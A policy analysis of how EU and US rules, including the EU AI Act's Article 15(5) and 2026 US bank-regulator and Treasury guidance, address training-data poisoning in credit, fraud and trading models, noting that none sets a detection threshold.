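No major EU or US document on AI or model risk specifies how small a manipulation a firm's checks must detect. The EU AI Act contains the only binding requirement that mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate the training data.

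High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading. A July 2026 amendment postponed the requirement, which now applies to credit models from 2 December 2027, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex. Systems in use before then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Routine retraining on new data probably isn't a change of design, so some older credit models may remain exempt for years.

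Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish compliance standards. Those standards could include a detection test, but for now each lender has to decide what counts as adequate. A planted-change test would at least give the lender a number to support that decision.

The main US guidance on banks' models is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued in April with two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to most credit and fraud models. It recommends assessing the quality and relevance of data and having independent experts challenge a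 model, but it does not mention data poisoning.

The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank simply for not following it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that ignored clear signs of tampering could therefore face regulatory action, even though no rule specifies which checks it must run.

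US regulators are paying more attention to AI but have added no requirements on poisoned data. In a spring 2026 report, the OCC listed data poisoning among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon as Banks* (2026). CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking banks about "kill switches" and plans for failures. In November, the OCC published a framework for examining generative and agentic AI. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says the framework covers procedures for suspending systems and reversing harmful actions but creates no new requirements.

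The US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026, is also voluntary. It has about 230 control objectives, and JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions* lists data quality and provenance among its main themes. ZwillGen expects the framework to become an important reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). A fund or bank could use it to ask a data vendor for signed deliveries and a record of revisions, which would become binding once the vendor agreed to them in a contract.
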